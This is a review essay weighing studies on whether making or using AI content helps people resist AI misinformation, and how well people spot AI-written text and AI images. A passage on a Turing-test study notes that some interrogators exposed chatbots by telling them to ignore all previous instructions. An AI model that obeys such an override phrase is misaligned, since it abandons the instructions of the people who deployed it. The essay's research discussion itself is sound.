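AI may be more useful as a partner in the exercise. The University of Oulu's *Research: AI chatbot shows promise in combating health misinformation* describes a chatbot called Forty that leads people through an inoculation conversation about one of four topics, including McGuire's example of daily toothbrushing. In an experiment with 65 people, those who talked with Forty became more resilient to health misinformation than those who read material or wrote an essay. Essay writers also produce arguments, so producing arguments can't by itself explain the result. The chatbot's responses to what people wrote may have helped, since McGuire thought people's first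 attempts at a defence were often poor. Forty's users practised defending a belief and were not asked to make anything deceptive.

### Breaking the News

*Breaking the News* (Huiyun Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-player game of the same name, set in a fictional country called Southland during an outbreak of "Zinc virus". One player, the Influencer, works for a company and promotes a traditional remedy that nobody has rigorously tested. The other, the Journalist, defends a medicine that has had inconsistent results in clinical trials. In each of four rounds, the players read invented news, the Influencer types a post, and the Journalist types a reply. The players compete for the trust of five citizens, all played by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The citizens react to each message and report how much they trust it. Some respond to emotional appeals and others to evidence.

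Players have to do much more here than in Bad News, where they mostly choose between prepared options. But the Influencers wrote the misinformation themselves, although players could buy hints, some of which GPT-4o had written. The AI simulated the Influencers' audience, so they practised persuading it and did not learn how to produce propaganda with AI.

The main outcome was truth discernment, meaning how well players could tell real headlines from fake ones. They judged 20 headlines, half of them fake, 7 to 10 days before the game and again right after it. Among the 44 players who answered every question, the average score rose from 11.5 to 12.5 out of 20, compared with the 10 expected from guessing.

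When researchers test the same people twice, which they call a within-subject design, a change in scores can't come from one group being better educated or more able than another. But this design alone can't show that playing caused the change. The players had seen the questions before, had at least a week to look up the answers, and could guess which result the researchers hoped for. To measure how much these factors contributed, researchers need people who take both tests without playing.

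Huiyun Tang and colleagues recruited a comparison group of 50 people, who spent about an hour reading 40 social media posts they knew were misinformation. After the game, players said they were more likely to verify information online, but the readers said the same after reading. Without the comparison group, the players' whole increase would have looked like an effect of the game.

On the headline test, the players improved significantly and the readers did not. This does not establish that playing works better than reading, because the researchers tested each group's change separately and did not test whether the players improved more. If the readers' scores also rose a little, a rough calculation from the reported statistics puts the difference between the groups at about 1.1 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of about 2. The paper also doesn't describe assigning people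 at random to play or read, so the groups may have differed from the start.

The results also combine the half of players who spread misinformation (Influencers) with the half who rebutted it (Journalists), so the improvement could have come mainly from either group. The Bad Vaxx trials separated the two roles, and fighting misinformation worked at least as well as spreading it. In an interview, one Influencer described realising that "the cost of creating rumors is so low", which is close to what Audrey Tang wanted the public to learn from the MacBook demonstration.

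The players' confidence in dealing with fake news did not change significantly. The readers became more confident, although their scores had not significantly improved. This favours active exercises, because it suggests that passive reading can create unearned confidence and that practice doesn't have to. The researchers think that finding no single strategy won over all five citizens may have tempered the players' confidence.

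### Learning to spot deepfakes, or just to suspect them

*Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation* (Zhang, Kim and Scott, 2025) compared text warnings about political deepfakes with an interactive game and with no preparation. *‘Inoculation’ helps people spot political deepfakes, study finds* (Zhang, 2026), an article for The Conversation, explains that players had to identify deepfakes in the game. They did not make any. All participants then watched a deepfake of either Joe Biden supporting abortion rights or Donald Trump opposing them.

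Both the text and the game led viewers to find the deepfakes less credible. Prepared viewers were also more aware of deepfakes and more inclined to debunk them and look for further information. Since nobody watched a genuine video, the drop in credibility could reflect skill at spotting deepfakes, general suspicion of videos, or both. It is unclear whether doubting the video protected people from its message. Those who saw a deepfake that contradicted their own views agreed *more* with the disinformation in it, and the abstract does not list lower agreement among the effects of inoculation.

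A study of Croatian schools, *The Role of AI Literacy and Media Education Interventions in Deconstructing Deepfakes* (Kanižaj and Ciboci Perša, 2026), did include genuine items, and its results are worrying. It tested 118 students in six secondary schools just before and just after a 35-minute workshop. The students saw ten deepfakes, learned signs of manipulation such as odd eye movements and mismatched sound, and followed a tutorial on detection tools, but they didn't make any deepfakes themselves.

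If we treat every wrong answer as the opposite label, the percentages in the paper give these approximate values for sensitivity (d') and response criterion (c):

| | Fakes called fake | Genuine items called fake | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, before | 81.4% | 25.4% | 1.56 | −0.12 |
| Photos, after | 88.7% | 64.7% | 0.83 | −0.79 |
| Videos, before | 85.2% | 27.9% | 1.63 | −0.23 |
| Videos, after | 90.3% | 41.6% | 1.51 | −0.54 |

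The students caught slightly more fakes after the workshop, but they also rejected nearly two thirds of the genuine photos. The average share of correct answers across the four kinds of item fell from 78% to 68%. For photos, sensitivity (the ability to tell real from fake) dropped by almost half. For videos, the main change was a stronger tendency to answer "fake".

Kanižaj and Ciboci Perša had predicted that students would get worse at recognising genuine content, and they warn about it. But they conclude in their abstract that the workshop improved students' "ability to assess digital authenticity", which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Students' average rating of their own skill rose from 3.31 to 3.56 out of 5, so their calibration seems to have got worse along with their accuracy.

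The students had learned the signs of a deepfake that the workshop taught. The share who knew that asymmetrical glasses can be a sign rose from 27.6% to 63.8%, and recognition of the other eight signs also rose. The problem may be that genuine photographs also contain smooth skin and blurred backgrounds, so a student looking for such signs will find them there too. Noticing the flaws in AI content may therefore not help the people who make it unless they also learn how often genuine content looks the same.

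The drop may be smaller than it appears. Each test seems to have included only one genuine photo, so a single odd-looking picture could account for much of the drop. Also, no group took both tests without the workshop.

*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that people can become more suspicious without becoming better at spotting false news. The researchers randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to conditions that included explainer videos on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can create political disinformation or art. The videos made people more likely to call online news false, but signal detection analysis showed no improvement in telling true news from false.

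The videos gave no tips for spotting fakes, so there was little reason to expect viewers to get better at it. The experiment therefore isolates fairly well the effect of learning only what AI can produce, though people might have been affected more strongly if they had made the images themselves instead of watching someone else do it.

### Lessons in which people make deepfakes

In *Empowering Youth to Combat Malicious Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Naffi, Charest and colleagues (2025) had people make AI content to prepare them for it. Sixteen people aged 18 to 24 took a nine-hour course in which they created deepfakes and assessed their own ability to counter disinformation. Université Laval (2024), where Naffi teaches, reported that participants managed to make deepfakes within three hours, and that those who had thought fighting AI disinformation was no concern of theirs changed their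 attitude after the experience. According to Naffi, participants learned firsthand by making deepfakes how accessible the technology is and how people could misuse it.

A change of attitude could be valuable, because people who don't think deepfakes concern them are unlikely to check whether what they see is real. But the evidence comes from workshops, interviews and focus groups, and describes what participants thought they had learned. There was no comparison group, so we don't know whether nine hours of discussion without making deepfakes would have had the same effect.

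There appears to be no published trial that randomly assigned people to make deepfakes, AI images or AI text and then tested their resistance against that of people who had only seen or read about such content. The studies closest to one compare as follows:

| Study | Did participants generate AI content? | Compared with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* | Not reported | Explanation alone; no preparation | Resistance to persuasion |
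| *Can Creating Misinformation Enable its Discernment?* | No AI use reported; they wrote headlines | Reading about the tactics; no preparation | Truth discernment |
| University of Oulu | They talked with a chatbot but made no fakes | Reading; writing an essay | Resistance to persuasion |
| Huiyun Tang and colleagues | No, they typed posts for an AI audience | Reading labelled misinformation | Truth discernment; confidence |
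| Zhang and colleagues | No, they tried to identify deepfakes | Text warning; no preparation | Credibility of a deepfake; agreement with its message |
| Kanižaj and Ciboci Perša | No, they looked at deepfakes | Their own earlier scores | Detection; confidence |
| Tulin and colleagues | No, they watched videos | People who saw neither video | Truth discernment |
| Naffi and colleagues | Yes, deepfakes | Nobody | None of the four; attitudes |

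The missing trial would not be hard to run. For *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (2023), researchers asked 39 people to make deepfakes, which only three had tried before, to find out whether beginners could do it. They did not address whether making deepfakes helps people resist them. A similar study could have participants judge a mix of genuine and fake videos before and after making deepfakes, and give the same test to people who only watch the resulting deepfakes. A chatbot version could use Komissarov's proposed game, in which players build distorting AI conversations. Komissarov also wants to know whether practice with one kind of AI distortion protects people against others, which none of the studies in the table settles.

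Most classroom studies of AI have not measured resistance to manipulation. In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (2024), 26 middle-school girls attended a 45- or 90-minute workshop. They seemed to overestimate ChatGPT at first and were more discerning about its abilities afterwards. That may help them question a chatbot's answers, but it is not evidence that they could resist a chatbot designed to manipulate them.

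*AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) surveyed 205 students before a series of workshops and 163 afterwards, mainly about their understanding of AI and their interest in technical careers. Before the workshops, 82.4% said they had seen deepfakes, 18.5% had shared them and 7.3%, or about 15 students, had created them. It would have been easy to test those 15 against their classmates, but they had chosen to make deepfakes and so may have differed in other ways too.

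## Frequent ChatGPT users who recognise AI-written text

The best evidence for the claim concerns written text and comes from people who had chosen to use AI themselves. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found five people who, without any training, could tell AI-written articles from human ones almost every time. All five often used language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for writing or editing.

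### Three hundred articles

The test used 300 English nonfiction articles in five batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. The researchers had a language model write a counterpart to each of these with the same title, subtitle and approximate length, so that readers couldn't identify the AI articles by their subject. Readers saw the articles in random order. For each one, they answered "human" or "AI", rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that had influenced them and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision. They were never told which answers were wrong.

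Four people read only the first batch, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the AI articles. They used language models rarely, never, or only for tasks other than writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing (a d' of about 0.1). The five frequent users, whom the researchers call experts, caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 3% to 4% (a d' of about 3.2). The experts flagged far fewer human articles than the others did, so general suspicion can't explain the gap.

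The experts then read four more batches. The table gives the percentage of AI articles each expert caught and, in brackets, the percentage of human articles they wrongly flagged as AI.

| Source of the AI articles | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 | Annotator 5 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.7 (3.3) | 96.7 (0) | 86.7 (6.7) | 90.0 (6.7) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |
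| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 (0) | 80.0 (30.0) | 100 (0) | 96.7 (13.3) | 93.3 (6.7) | 100 (0) |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100 (0) | 86.7 (10.0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (10.0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |
| o1-pro | 96.7 (6.7) | 90.0 (10.0) | 16.7 (0) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 96.7 (0) |
| o1-pro, disguised | 90.0 (23.3) | 86.7 (10.0) | 0 (3.3) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |

The experts' majority vote was wrong about one of the 300 articles, labelling a piece by o1-pro as human-written. Only one of the automatic detectors in the study, a commercial product called Pangram, did about as well. But people usually read alone, and the experts were less accurate individually. The percentages in the table work out to between 12 and 64 errors for each of the five.

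### What the experts noticed

Vocabulary came up in 53.1% of the experts' explanations. The experts knew which words AI systems overused at the time, such as "testament", "crucial" and "delve", while the non-experts tended to treat any fancy word as a sign of AI. Sentence structure came next, at 35.9%. AI articles often had lists of three and sentences built around "not only" and "but also". The experts also knew that AI text is usually free of grammatical mistakes, whereas the non-experts expected human writing to be more grammatical.

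Some cues were harder to list. In the AI articles, everyone quoted tended to speak in the same polished voice as the article, and the endings were tidy and vaguely optimistic. One expert responded to such an ending by writing "Hello, AI." The five experts did not all rely on the same cues. Only Annotator 1 noticed that the invented people in AI articles often had the same names, although an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude. These differences help explain why the vote did better than any one reader.

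For the third batch, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite its own articles one sentence at a time, a common way of getting AI text past automatic detectors. One detector, Fast-DetectGPT, caught all of GPT-4o's original articles but only 56.7% of the paraphrased ones. The experts' vote was still correct for every article. Rewriting single sentences does not change the article's order, the placement of quotations or the tidy ending. Because GPT-4o did the rewriting, its overused words also came back. The experts mentioned AI vocabulary in 88% of their explanations of paraphrased articles, compared with 69.8% for unparaphrased articles.

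For the last batch, the researchers tried harder to fool the experts. They paid them to list their cues, compiled the lists into a guide, and instructed o1-pro, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, to write articles that avoided everything in it. Four of the five experts still caught 87% to 100% of these articles. Some AI habits remained despite the instructions, such as giving people titles like "Dr." and "Prof.", but the experts were less sure of themselves and gave 15.1% of their judgements the lowest confidence rating.

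Annotator 3, a copyeditor who used ChatGPT every day, did far worse. She or he had caught nearly all the AI articles in the second and third batches, but caught only 16.7% of those by o1-pro and none of the disguised ones. Annotator 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both freely. Without feedback, the annotator could not discover that the rule had stopped working.

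The skill carried over to systems they hadn't used for most of the experts, but not reliably. Of the four who had never used Claude, three caught at least 96.7% of its articles. The fourth, Annotator 2, who concentrated on vocabulary, caught only 80% and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the same batch. All the models in the test date from 2024, and knowing that a system overuses "delve" stops helping once the system no longer overuses it.

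### How the researchers found their experts

These results don't show that using ChatGPT made the five experts good at the task, because of how the researchers chose them. Russell and colleagues began with five people of mixed experience. One, who edited AI-generated text every day, scored almost perfectly and became Annotator 1. The other four became the non-experts. The researchers then looked for more people like Annotator 1.

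According to an appendix to the paper, the researchers recruited ten people who frequently used language models, had edited AI text, and had a professional background in writing or editing. Each judged five difficult articles, and the five people who got at least four right went on to judge the full batch of 60. Four of those got at least 54 right and became the other experts.

The researchers accepted people as experts only if they got at least 90% of the first batch right, so the group was almost certain to do well on that batch, and 92.7% is not the average for frequent users. Six of the ten recruits had the right background but didn't qualify. Some of the six might have done well on the full batch, because they were screened on hard articles, which at most two of the original five readers had judged correctly. This method suits the researchers' stated aim of finding the upper limit of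 human ability, but it doesn't show that people who often write with AI are, as a group, excellent detectors.

Five of the 11 people with the relevant background were excellent readers, and none of the other four were. If the background made no difference and the five excellent readers were distributed at random among the 15 people, all five would still be among the 11 about 15% of the time. This calculation is a little unfair to the frequent users, since only they faced the difficult screening articles, but it shows that a comparison this small can establish little.

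Even a firmer link between using AI and recognising its writing could have other causes. People who edit for a living may notice repeated phrases whether or not they use a chatbot. Working with words can't be the full explanation, since three of the four non-experts also did so: one was a writer, one did transcription and editing, and one was an English tutor and copywriter. The fourth worked in finance and operations and used chatbots daily, but not for writing. The non-experts' scores suggest that ordinary chatbot use is not enough to make someone good at recognising AI-written text.

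The experts' shared experience was closer to editing AI text than to generating it. An editor reads a lot of AI text slowly, knows where it came from, and has human writing to compare it with. Someone could get the same practice by reading a collection of articles they know are AI-written, without prompting a model. It's also possible that people who are already good at judging prose are more likely to find work correcting AI text.

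### Larger groups of AI users

Using AI often may not be enough to teach people to recognise its writing. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested 254 Czech speakers who had not been selected for skill. They read pairs of short passages, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o, and tried to pick the human one. They also reported how often they used AI, on an eight-point scale from never to every day. Frequency of use did not predict accuracy, whether or not participants were told after each pair if they were right. Those who weren't told chose correctly 55.4% of the time.

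This is the best counter-evidence to Russell and colleagues, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. In the group without feedback, the 95% interval includes daily users having about twice the odds of a correct answer as people who never use AI, which could mean 67% correct instead of 50%. The interval does rule out a gap as large as the one between Russell's two groups, where the experts' odds were about 15 times as high. The passages were also only about 100 words long, so readers had little chance to notice a tidy ending or a repeated name such as Emily, and the question about AI use covered every kind of use, not writing specifically.

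One result from the Czech experiment does fit with Russell's. Among people who got no feedback, those who believed that AI writes grammatically correct text did better. The researchers tested many characteristics and advise caution about this result. But Russell's non-experts were wrong about the same point, so a correct belief about AI text may help people more than hours spent using AI.

People who know a lot about language models can be good at recognising AI-written text. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, had 19 researchers and practitioners judge texts in nine languages, and their accuracy averaged 87.6%. They scored 100% on some sets of news articles, but only about 50%, no better than guessing, on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia entries. Most of the tasks put a human text and an AI text side by side, which makes the choice easier, and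 some participants had spent a year or two researching AI-text detection. The study had no ordinary readers for comparison, so it can't show how much the participants' expertise contributed.

Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, tested 194 American adults under 35 on short texts by GPT-3.5, a model from the early days of ChatGPT. Participants were right 57% of the time. The study did not measure AI use, but participants who spent more time on smartphones and social media were more likely to mistake AI texts for human ones, so merely coming across AI text online doesn't seem to teach people to recognise it. People who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning were better at telling the two apart. If people who take up AI for demanding work also tend to reason well, their reasoning ability could account for differences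 between AI users and non-users.

Conversation is a different test because people can ask questions. In a Turing test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a human or a machine and tries to tell which it is. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), interrogators who said they knew more about language models were more accurate (p = 0.012), but those who used chatbots more often were not. However, the researchers tested at least five characteristics, and five tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 6% of the time. Interrogators also became more accurate as they played more games, which again suggests that practice at judging helps more than practice at using chatbots.

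In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a harder version with 126 students and 158 people recruited online, and the effect of knowledge did not reappear. Each interrogator talked to a person and a machine simultaneously for up to five minutes. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy young person who used slang, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequency of chatbot use predicted accuracy in either group. The most successful interrogators typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions, such as telling it to ignore all previous ones. Few interrogators tried such tricks, though heavy users might be expected to know them. In 61% of the games, interrogators made small talk.

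*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that 1,054 people could not distinguish AI-written news from human-written news. The models tested were no newer than GPT-4o, so the study adds less than its date suggests. The researchers asked participants how familiar they were with AI but gave no result for that question. People who said they were familiar with fake news identified the source more accurately (r = 0.35), but about 98% of the texts came from AI, so anyone inclined to answer "machine" would have scored well without any skill. The paper also states that each participant judged at least five texts, which would give at least 5,270 judgements, but it reports only 2,318.

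*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finnish, held in May 2026. A language model passed the test, even though 83% of the 66 people who signed up used language models and 18% used them daily. Only 36 people completed the experiment, and there were few non-users for comparison, so it would be hard to tell whether frequent users did better than the rest.

### When nobody mentions AI

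Everyone in these experiments knew that AI might have written some of the text. People reading ordinary email get no such warning, so they may not think to look for signs of AI writing.

In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, who was either thanking a friend, applying for a job as a nanny or data analyst, or commenting on a colleague's project. ChatGPT had written all the emails, with light editing. The researchers told some participants that Alex had written the message alone, others that AI had generated all of it, and others that it could be either. They told the remaining participants nothing about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten qualities, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence.

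The average ratings, on a standardised scale, were 0.39 when participants believed that Alex had written the email and −0.94 when they believed that AI had. Participants who had heard nothing about AI gave an average of 0.43, so they treated Alex just like someone known to have written every word. Being told that the email could be either brought the average down to 0.13. From these figures Zhu and Molnar estimate how likely the uncertain group thought it was that AI had written the message. If people's impression is a weighted average of the two certain cases, the weight on AI is

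p = (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.2

or about one chance in five. That assumes people average in this way, and they may not. As Zhu and Molnar point out, someone who suspects AI may still give the sender the benefit of the doubt, because a false accusation could cost more than being fooled.

Many of these trusting readers used AI for the same purpose themselves. In the whole sample, 45.7% had written or edited a message to someone with AI in the previous two weeks. People who rated themselves as more expert and more familiar with AI did not form different impressions of Alex. The main article does not report this result for people's own use of AI, but use was fairly closely correlated with self-rated expertise (r = 0.53), so a strong effect of use would probably have shown up in the expertise result too. Frequent users did give higher estimates of how many people write messages with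 AI. They seem to have known that it was common but not applied that knowledge to the email in front of them.

Participants had little reason to question a message that the researchers had asked them to imagine receiving. Zhu and Molnar also collected their data in November 2024, and people may have become more suspicious since. Still, the result fits the small experiment in Ramos's review, in which people judged their partner far more accurately after a brief warning that it might be an AI. Russell's experts had an even clearer prompt, since their only task was to look for AI-written text. The test on 300 articles didn't measure whether they would notice it in their own inboxes.

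### Recognising the author and resisting the argument

How much recognising AI-written text protects a reader depends on how the text is meant to influence them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of the research, defines persuasion as influencing people through their own thinking, in a way they could in principle resist. Deception is a narrower category, in which the influence depends on giving someone a false belief. An invented restaurant review is deceptive because it works only if the reader thinks a customer ate there, so recognising it as AI-written removes most of its force. An argument for a housing policy can persuade readers whatever they believe about who wrote it, so recognising it as AI-written may protect them less.

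Jones and Bergen give several reasons AI might be persuasive that don't depend on its passing for human. A language model can draw on far more facts than most people know and can tailor its case to each person. They cite research by Costello and others in which conversations with a language model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Those researchers partly credited the model's knowledge of obscure versions of the theories and the usual counterarguments. Such knowledge would be just as useful to a model arguing for something false.

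People are slightly less willing to share a text when they think AI wrote it. Participants in the experiment by Chein and colleagues also rated how likely they were to share each item. The average was 37.5 for texts they thought a human had written and 33.3 for those they attributed to AI. AI texts they mistook for human ones averaged 38.4, so willingness to share followed the perceived author rather than the actual one. Better detection might therefore reduce the spread of AI text a little, but people may still accept the argument of an AI text they hesitate to share.

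The cues that made Russell's experts so accurate at spotting AI-written text would not have helped them judge an argument. Overused words and matching quotations are evidence of how an article was written, but they can appear in an accurate article as easily as in a misleading one. Russell and colleagues did not examine whether the 300 articles were true or whether any changed a reader's mind.

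## Five short lessons on spotting AI-generated images

People who generate images can learn how a generator works and what its mistakes look like. Arguments for hands-on experience tend to treat these as a single benefit, but *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested them in separate lessons. The study randomly assigned 1,200 American adults to one of five short lessons or to no lesson, then measured how well they could tell AI images from photographs. Participants didn't make any images, so the experiment can't directly test whether hands-on experience helps, but it does suggest which part of what image makers learn is useful.

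### The lessons and their results

One group read five tips about common errors in AI-generated images. The tips covered bodies (missing or merged fingers), a too-perfect look (glossy skin, windswept hair), objects that couldn't work or nonsensical lettering, impossible shadows and reflections, and culturally or historically unlikely scenes. Another group read the same tips, each with an AI image that contained the error and a sentence pointing it out. In one image, a man brushes his teeth while his reflection holds the toothbrush in the wrong hand.

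A game used the same tips and images, but players had to find each error themselves and click on it within 30 seconds to earn points. In a practice exercise without tips, people judged five photographs and five AI images and learned after each one whether they were right. The remaining group read a paragraph explaining that AI learns patterns from millions of pictures and then produces new images from a typed request. The paragraph didn't mention any errors.

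Everyone then judged 15 new images, ten AI-generated and five photographs. Two weeks later, about seven in ten came back and judged a different set of 15. The researchers excluded people who failed their attention or honesty checks, finished unusually quickly or slowly, or gave every image the same answer, which left 1,112 people.

| Lesson | AI images recognised | Photographs recognised | AI images recognised two weeks later |
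|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 63.5% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 68.1% |
| Tips with examples | 74.3% | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 61.5% |
| Explanation of image generation | 64.5% | 84.0% | 64.0% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 63.6% |

Only the written tips and the tips with examples significantly improved recognition of AI images. After two weeks, no group was significantly better than the people who had received no lesson.

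The written tips worked less well on AI images that had gone viral, such as the fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest. The tips raised recognition of viral images by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 11 for the other AI images. People without a lesson already recognised more of the viral images, so there was less room to improve, but viral images are also the fakes that most people come across.

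The failure of the practice exercise is surprising, because people in other experiments improved quickly once they were told whether their answers were right. *Human detection of machine manipulated media* (2019) reports that the accuracy of more than 15,000 people rose by over ten points within ten images. In *Feedback and education improve human detection of image manipulation on social media*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) found that people who received feedback classified 22.1 of 32 images correctly, compared with 18.0 for people who did not. Adding lessons on editing techniques to the feedback raised the score only to 22.3.

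Both of those experiments gave feedback throughout the test, whereas Geissler's participants got it only on ten practice images. The fakes in those two experiments were also less varied. The 2019 experiment used a program that removed objects from photographs, and Hoq and colleagues used four types of photo editing. Ten examples may be enough for people to learn to spot one kind of edit, but too few for them to work out, without hints, the many ways an AI image can go wrong.

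### The second study

Geissler and colleagues had not preregistered their main study, that is, committed to hypotheses and an analysis in advance. They therefore preregistered a second one, with 600 people and the same lessons and images, and analysed the answers of 561. People without a lesson recognised 68.5% of the AI images. Those given the written tips (79.8%), the tips with examples (81.1%) or the game (77.7%) recognised significantly more. The explanation (71.8%) and the practice exercise (69.2%) again made no significant difference.

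The game's apparent success disappears once photographs are taken into account. Players recognised 74.8% of photographs as real, significantly fewer than the 83.3% for people without a lesson. These averages give a sensitivity (d') of about 1.43 for players and 1.45 for people without a lesson, so the game seems to have made people more suspicious but no more skilled. Players had searched for errors in images they knew to be fake, much as people do when they inspect their own AI images. But that can't fully explain their suspicion, because people who read the tips with examples also saw only fakes, and in this study they recognised photographs about as well as people without a lesson.

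In the second study, people who had read the tips with examples still recognised significantly more AI images after two weeks than those without a lesson (77.5% against 68.9%). The corresponding gap in the main study was 4.9 points, which was not significant but could still be real. Together, the results suggest that the tips with examples lose perhaps half their effect in two weeks.

### Whether people still trusted photographs

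Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons improved detection "while maintaining trust in real images", but their equivalence tests don't establish that trust was maintained. An equivalence test can show that a difference is too small to matter. The researchers set the acceptable change at up to 5 percentage points, so a lesson passes only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies within 5 points of zero.

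People given the tips with examples scored 4.0 points lower at recognising photographs than people given no lesson. The 98% interval runs from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 9.2, so the lesson could have done no harm or considerable harm. The researchers treat such inconclusive results as support for their hypothesis that the lessons don't make people more sceptical, but these results don't rule out harm. The loss became statistically significant when the researchers included answers they had excluded because people had seen the image before or had trouble loading it. But that analysis seems to count people more than once, which would make the interval too narrow.

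One lesson, the explanation of image generation, does appear to pass. Its interval in the main study runs from −4.7 to 4.7 points, just inside the limit, although the paper lists this result as undecided too. Learning how generators work apparently didn't make people doubt photographs, but the second study was too small to confirm this.

On average across the two studies, with more weight on the more precise one, each kind of tips lowered scores on photographs by about 2.5 points. That loss is small compared with the gains on AI images, but the estimate is uncertain, partly because each person judged only five photographs at a time.

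Other studies show more clearly that training can also make people doubt real content. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* reports an experiment with 184 people in which a short training session improved recognition of synthetic faces but worsened recognition of real ones. The trained group ended up only 2.79 points more accurate than the control group. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025) had 1,012 people rate headlines from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). Tips about AI images lowered average belief in false headlines from 4.35 to 3.62, but also lowered belief in real ones from 4.90 to 4.40. The tips slightly improved people's ability to tell real headlines from false ones, with the median d' rising from 0.25 to 0.40.

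Every false headline in that experiment came with an AI-generated image and every true headline with a real one, so people who could tell whether an image was AI-generated could also tell whether its headline was true. Online, whether an image is AI-generated isn't a reliable guide to whether its headline is true.

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that training can improve skill and not just suspicion. In one test, people saw two faces at once and had to pick the AI-generated one, so being suspicious of everything couldn't help them. People who had spent about five minutes learning to spot visible flaws and practising with feedback did better than untrained people. But the two groups came from separate samples, so part of the difference could have existed before the training.

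### A thousand images

The main study's averages show what a better score could mean outside an experiment. People without a lesson called 61.3% of AI images and 16.0% of photographs fake. For those who read the tips with examples, the figures were 74.3% and 20.0%. Sensitivity and the response criterion (c) are therefore:

No lesson: d' = 0.29 + 0.99 = 1.28, and c = −½(0.29 − 0.99) = 0.35

Tips with examples: d' = 0.65 + 0.84 = 1.49, and c = −½(0.65 − 0.84) ≈ 0.09

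People became somewhat better at telling AI images from genuine ones, and they also lost most of their initial tendency to call images genuine. The drop in that tendency alone would have raised recognition of AI images to about 71%, so it could account for roughly 9 of the 13 points gained. In the second study, by the same calculation, it accounts for about 7 of the 13 points, so roughly half of the gain came from improved skill.

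Now suppose people judge 1,000 images of which 100 are AI-generated, and keep the same rates.

| | AI images called fake | Photographs called fake | Share of "fake" answers that are right | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 61 | 144 | 30% | 183 |
| Tips with examples | 74 | 180 | 29% | 206 |

After the lesson, people catch 13 more fakes but also mistake 36 more photographs for fakes, so they make more mistakes in total and their "fake" verdicts are no more trustworthy than before. In the experiment, they made fewer mistakes because two thirds of the images were AI-generated. At these rates, the lesson reduces total mistakes only if more than about 23% of images are fake.

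The calculation depends heavily on how much accuracy people lose on photographs, which is uncertain. If they lost none, 34% of the "fake" answers would be right. People might also grow less suspicious when they see few fakes. Whether catching 13 extra fakes justifies wrongly rejecting 36 photographs depends on what people do after they judge an image fake. If they only look up where it came from, the mistakes do little harm.

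### Showing people how faces are made

In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) tried to show people how AI generates faces instead of describing the process. Their 237 participants judged 32 faces per test, half real and half synthetic, before training and after each of two training sessions. The synthetic faces came from two versions of StyleGAN, a system that generates portraits of people who don't exist.

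The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three kinds of training. One group learned about visible flaws, such as mismatched earrings, blotchy skin and distorted backgrounds. Another group pressed one button to see three real faces, then another to see a synthetic face of the same sex or race, and repeated this eight times per session. The third group received both kinds of training.

Across the groups, recognition of synthetic faces rose from 52.0% to 71.3% after the first session, while recognition of real faces fell from 64% to 59.2%. These averages imply that people became better at telling the faces apart (d' rose from about 0.41 to 0.79) and went from slightly favouring "real" to slightly favouring "synthetic" (c fell from 0.15 to −0.16). The second session brought no further gain, and recognition of real faces fell slightly to 56.8%. There was no untrained group, so practice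 may have contributed to the improvement, although Geissler's participants without a lesson barely improved between their two tests.

People who watched the demonstration improved about as much overall as those who learned the flaws. But the demonstration explained very little about how images are generated, so this is weak evidence that understanding generation helps, even though it looks more encouraging than Geissler's result. StyleGAN learns from a large collection of faces and doesn't build a portrait out of three photographs. The researchers had also prepared the synthetic faces in advance, so pressing the button only revealed one.

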